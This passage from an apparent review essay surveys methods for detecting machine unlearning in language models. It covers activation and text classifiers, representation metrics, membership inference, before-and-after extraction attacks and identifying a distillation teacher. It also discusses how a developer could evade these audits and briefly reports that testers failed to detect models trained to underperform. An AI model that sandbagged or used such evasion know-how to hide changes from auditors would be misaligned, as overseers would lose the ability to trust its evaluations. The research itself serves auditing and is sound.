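Using activations instead of text raised the classifiers' accuracy in ordinary chat above 99% for all four models. NPO was easier to detect because it makes a model's answers worse in general. From text alone, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time with every model, both on the forgotten topic and in ordinary chat.

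A reader can't always see RMU's effect on answers to unrelated questions. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the original Yi-34B and its RMU version both correctly answered a question about spatial clustering algorithms and gave sensible explanations. But across 3,000 exam questions, the RMU version's activations had clearly shifted in a few middle layers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. Yi-34B was easier to detect than the other three models, but the four come from different families, only one is large, and the 8B LLaMA was slightly easier to detect from text than the 14B Qwen. The evidence for a size trend is therefore only suggestive.

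The classifier's accuracy also depends on its training data. Half of its training questions were about the forgotten topic and half were general. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on the forgotten topic, its accuracy on LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers to exam questions fell from 79% to 52%. An outsider therefore needs answers from both an altered and an unaltered model, and some idea of what the developer removed. A classifier trained on one model does not always work on another. Classifiers trained on the other three models scored between 75% and 82% on LLaMA and between 49% and 98% on Qwen.

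This study did not test copying a weaker model, so any lesson for that method is an inference. RMU and NPO push a model away from its old behaviour without giving it a realistic answer to imitate. A weaker model would supply such answers, so the altered model's text on the forgotten topic should look more natural. Its activations would probably still change. RMU includes training to preserve everything outside the forgotten topic, yet a classifier could detect it from activations even in ordinary chat. But a similar classifier could presumably also tell the original from a retrained reference, since separate training runs produce different activations.

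In an auditing exercise that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, testers could not reliably pick out models that had been trained to underperform.

### Whether the inside matches the retrained reference

*RULER*, by Cosma and Finke, makes the comparison with a retrained reference and includes a weak teacher. The teacher is an untrained network, which a student copies on the forget set. Cosma and Finke adapted this method, known as the incompetent teacher, and tested it on ten tables of data, such as income and credit records. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records from each table.

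The altered models passed the usual checks on outputs. They kept their accuracy, and a membership inference attack did about as well as guessing. Cosma and Finke then looked at the network's last internal layer, which represents each record as a list of 128 numbers. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Their main measure, $M_2$, needs the retrained reference. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the altered model's list for record $x$ and the reference's list for the same record. Then

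$$M_2 = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{forget set}} s(x) - \operatorname{median}_{x \in \text{retain set}} s(x).$$

If forgotten records average 0.985 and the median retained record scores 0.990, $M_2$ is −0.005. The ideal value is zero, and a negative value means the altered model agrees with the reference less on forgotten records than on retained ones.

The other measure, $M_4$, needs only the altered model and a list of the records the developer removed. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks the closeness of that match against the closest matches among the retained records themselves. A forgotten record that is typical of the retained ones should rank in the middle, at 0.50. A higher rank suggests that the model still holds information about the record, and a lower one suggests that unlearning moved it too far from the retained records.

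| Share of records forgotten | $M_2$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0031 | 0.528 |
| 5% | −0.0037 | 0.514 |
| 10% | −0.0048 | 0.505 |

$M_2$ was negative on all ten datasets at every share, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. $M_4$ did not differ significantly from 0.50. So the student's representations differed from the reference's, but only by a few thousandths on a scale where nearly every record scores close to 1.

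Some of that difference may arise because $M_2$ compares the mean of the forgotten records with the median of the retained ones. A few retained records match the reference unusually badly, which pulls their mean below their median, so the mean of any random group of records would tend to fall below that median even if nobody had tried to forget them. Cosma and Finke checked this for four other unlearning methods. When they compared mean with mean, only 3 of 12 results stayed significant and 5 changed sign. They don't report the same check for the incompetent teacher, but its result may well survive, because its gaps are larger than the biggest shift this caused for the other methods, about 0.0024. Pairs of independently retrained models gave values centred on zero, which supports the original measure.

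The networks are also tiny, with two hidden layers, and Cosma and Finke trained them on all the data at once. When they used small batches, as developers of large models do, $M_2$ changed sign for three of the four other methods. Their version of the incompetent teacher also differs from the original. It replaces the competent teacher for the retained records with the true labels, but still pulls the student towards the random network.

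An outsider could not calculate $M_2$, because it requires the retrained reference. Cosma and Finke say they found no exploitable risk for someone who sees only a classifier's outputs. Their result is better read as a warning to developers that a model can pass the standard output checks and still differ internally from the reference.

*The Unseen Threat*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found that after unlearning, a model may still recognise slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples when a model retrained without them fails to. This difference appears in the outputs, so a tester can tell the two models apart without access to their activations, but the tester needs the forgotten examples.

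### What the developer removed

An outsider who already suspects unlearning may want to know what the developer removed. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 258 altered models. The researchers usually made Llama-2 7B forget the answer to a single question, about either one of TOFU's invented authors or a real public figure. The attacker then had to pick the forgotten question out of five, without being told its answer. An earlier version of the study, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), describes the tests in detail.

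| What the attacker used | Forgotten question identified |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Loss under the altered model | 20–23% |
| Gradients across all weights | 40.5% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Gradients in the added weights relative to the rest | 99.0% |

A gradient measures how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a question. Unlearning seems to leave the forgotten question with unusually large gradients, even when its loss looks ordinary. The most successful attack picked the forgotten question out of 1,000 candidates 98% of the time. In a harder test with 2,878 questions, it first picked likely topics and then searched the questions within them, and it identified the right one in 27 of 30 models.

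However, that attack relies on the researchers having altered the models with LoRA, because it compares gradients in LoRA's added matrices with gradients in the original weights. A developer can prevent this comparison by merging the matrices into the weights before release. With gradients from the original weights alone, the attacker found the question only 33% of the time. The researchers expect their results to extend to full fine-tuning because the size of the added matrices made little difference, but they did not test this.

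Each model also trained on its forgotten question for 600 rounds, which is a lot of training to remove one fact. In these experiments, the attack became more confident as the number of forgotten questions rose from 1 to 20, so spreading the training over a whole topic may not leave fainter traces.

Deepak and colleagues mostly used a form of gradient ascent. They suggest that training a model on plausible alternative answers might be harder to detect, because it would create uncertainty instead of a sharp rise in loss. A weaker model's guesses would be a natural source of such answers. If the researchers are right, training on them could leave fewer traces than the methods in these tests, but nobody has tried it.

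The most relevant test for counterfactual ignorance is whether an outsider can tell a forgotten fact from one the model never learned. SVELA, a 2026 competition, set this task using invented people. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli summarised a model's logits as it answered each question, using measures such as their spread and entropy, then trained a classifier to label each fact as retained, forgotten or never learned.

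Their classifier did badly, with a macro-F1 between 0.28 and 0.33 on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the labels were equally common. The classifier did slightly better when it combined several questions about the same person. The poor result is encouraging for developers worried about outsiders who can see a model's probabilities, but it covers only one entry and two small models. Another entry, *MALTO at SVELA* by Munis, Sabato and colleagues, also used the model's attention patterns, which may carry more information.

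### Comparing the model before and after

The loss comparison in the table above more than doubled the attacker's success without using gradients, but it required the original model. An attacker could realistically have that model if a company had published its weights, because the company can't make people delete copies they have already downloaded. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) showed that someone who can query a language model before and after unlearning can infer whether a particular text was removed. With access to the weights, the attacker could also reconstruct some of the removed text.

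Even perfect unlearning can leave removed text open to extraction by an attacker who also has access to the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (NeurIPS 2025) tested exact unlearning, where the new model is the reference itself, retrained without the removed text. The attacker had both models' logits and used the old model to steer the new one towards that text. In some cases, this doubled the amount of data the attacker could extract. The attack worked on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and on simulated medical records.

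According to the theory, the old model and the retrained reference differ by exactly the forget set's contribution. In the four-company example, that contribution is positive only for the true buyer, so anyone with both models could compare them and identify the company the deleted reports had named.

Copying a weaker model would leak the answer in the same way. The true buyer's difference would be +1.28 nats, and the others' would again be negative. But if the strong model copied the weaker one on everything, other questions would show large differences too. In the earlier sum, the right answer's log-probability would change by 1.36 nats, so an attacker who ranked questions by how much the model had changed would put the sum above the deleted news story. The attacker would find it harder to identify the deleted story, but easier to see that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

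Even the retrained reference would let an outsider with both versions learn something, so it would be unreasonable to require that they learn nothing. A fairer requirement is that the outsider learns no more from the altered model than from the reference. The altered model would usually fail this requirement, because the capability gap adds differences that retraining would not have produced.

### Which model supplied the answers

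A strong model that copies a weaker one may also pick up its style, which could identify the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's text is enough to identify its teacher. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on the outputs of five larger models and tried to work out which had taught each student.

The obvious ways to identify a student model's teacher failed. Students' word choices were not consistently closer to their own teacher's than to another model's, and teachers did not consistently assign the highest probability to their own students' text. Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues counted common sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun and preposition ("a quiet film about"). A simple classifier using these patterns picked the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time,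 depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. An accusation would need stronger evidence than this.

An outsider with access to the student's probabilities and an earlier version of the student can do much better. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each candidate teacher's text was under the student, then subtracted how probable it had been under the earlier version. Suppose one candidate's text has an average loss of 1.3 nats per token under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, while another's goes from 0.75 to 0.7. The second text is easier to predict, but the first became much more probable during training, so the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher.

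The method identified the teacher of all 19 students the researchers had trained, choosing from four candidates each time. In one test, training on 32 examples left enough of a trace to identify the teacher. The method also picked the right teacher out of ten for seven publicly released models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Using probability under the student alone mostly picked the wrong teacher. The method still worked when the test questions came from a different subject, such as mathematics instead of code. Copying a weaker model only on the forgotten topic might therefore leave signs in answers on other topics, although training the student on its own original answers to other questions could suppress them.

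The method has several weaknesses that would help a developer who used a weaker model:

- Identification failed completely for the DeepSeek students when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers and left out its reasoning. Answers about a forgotten topic may be short, with no reasoning to copy.
- When the teacher had followed unusual instructions about style, the method identified it for only two of four students. Showing the candidates examples of the student's writing raised that to three.
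- It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher than to pick the likeliest one. With the true teacher sometimes missing from the list, accuracy was 83% for new students but 61% when the test involved a teacher that the researchers had not used to set their threshold.

A developer's own smaller model would be especially hard to identify. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to models of unknown origin, they excluded close relatives of the model they were testing, because relatives tend to match whether or not one copied the other. A match between a company's large model and its small one would therefore be weak evidence of copying.

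These studies all involve student models that learned from stronger or similarly capable models, usually across whole tasks. A strong model that copied a weaker one on a single topic would have a different problem, because its answers on that topic would be inconsistent with its answers on others. It might reason carefully about nineteen viruses but write short, confused answers about the twentieth. It might also decline questions about that virus far more or far less often than it declines other questions it can't answer.

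An outsider could look for this using only text, without the original model or a list of possible teachers. The tester could supply the missing facts and see whether the model can use them. Ignorance of the twentieth virus alone would not be suspicious, because a retrained reference model would not know about it either. On the earlier question about a forgotten company's growth rate, a strong model that had copied a weaker model's bad arithmetic might calculate the rate incorrectly for that company but correctly for all the others, which missing data would not easily explain. None of these detection studies included such a test, though it would require little more than a list of companies and some invented revenue figures.
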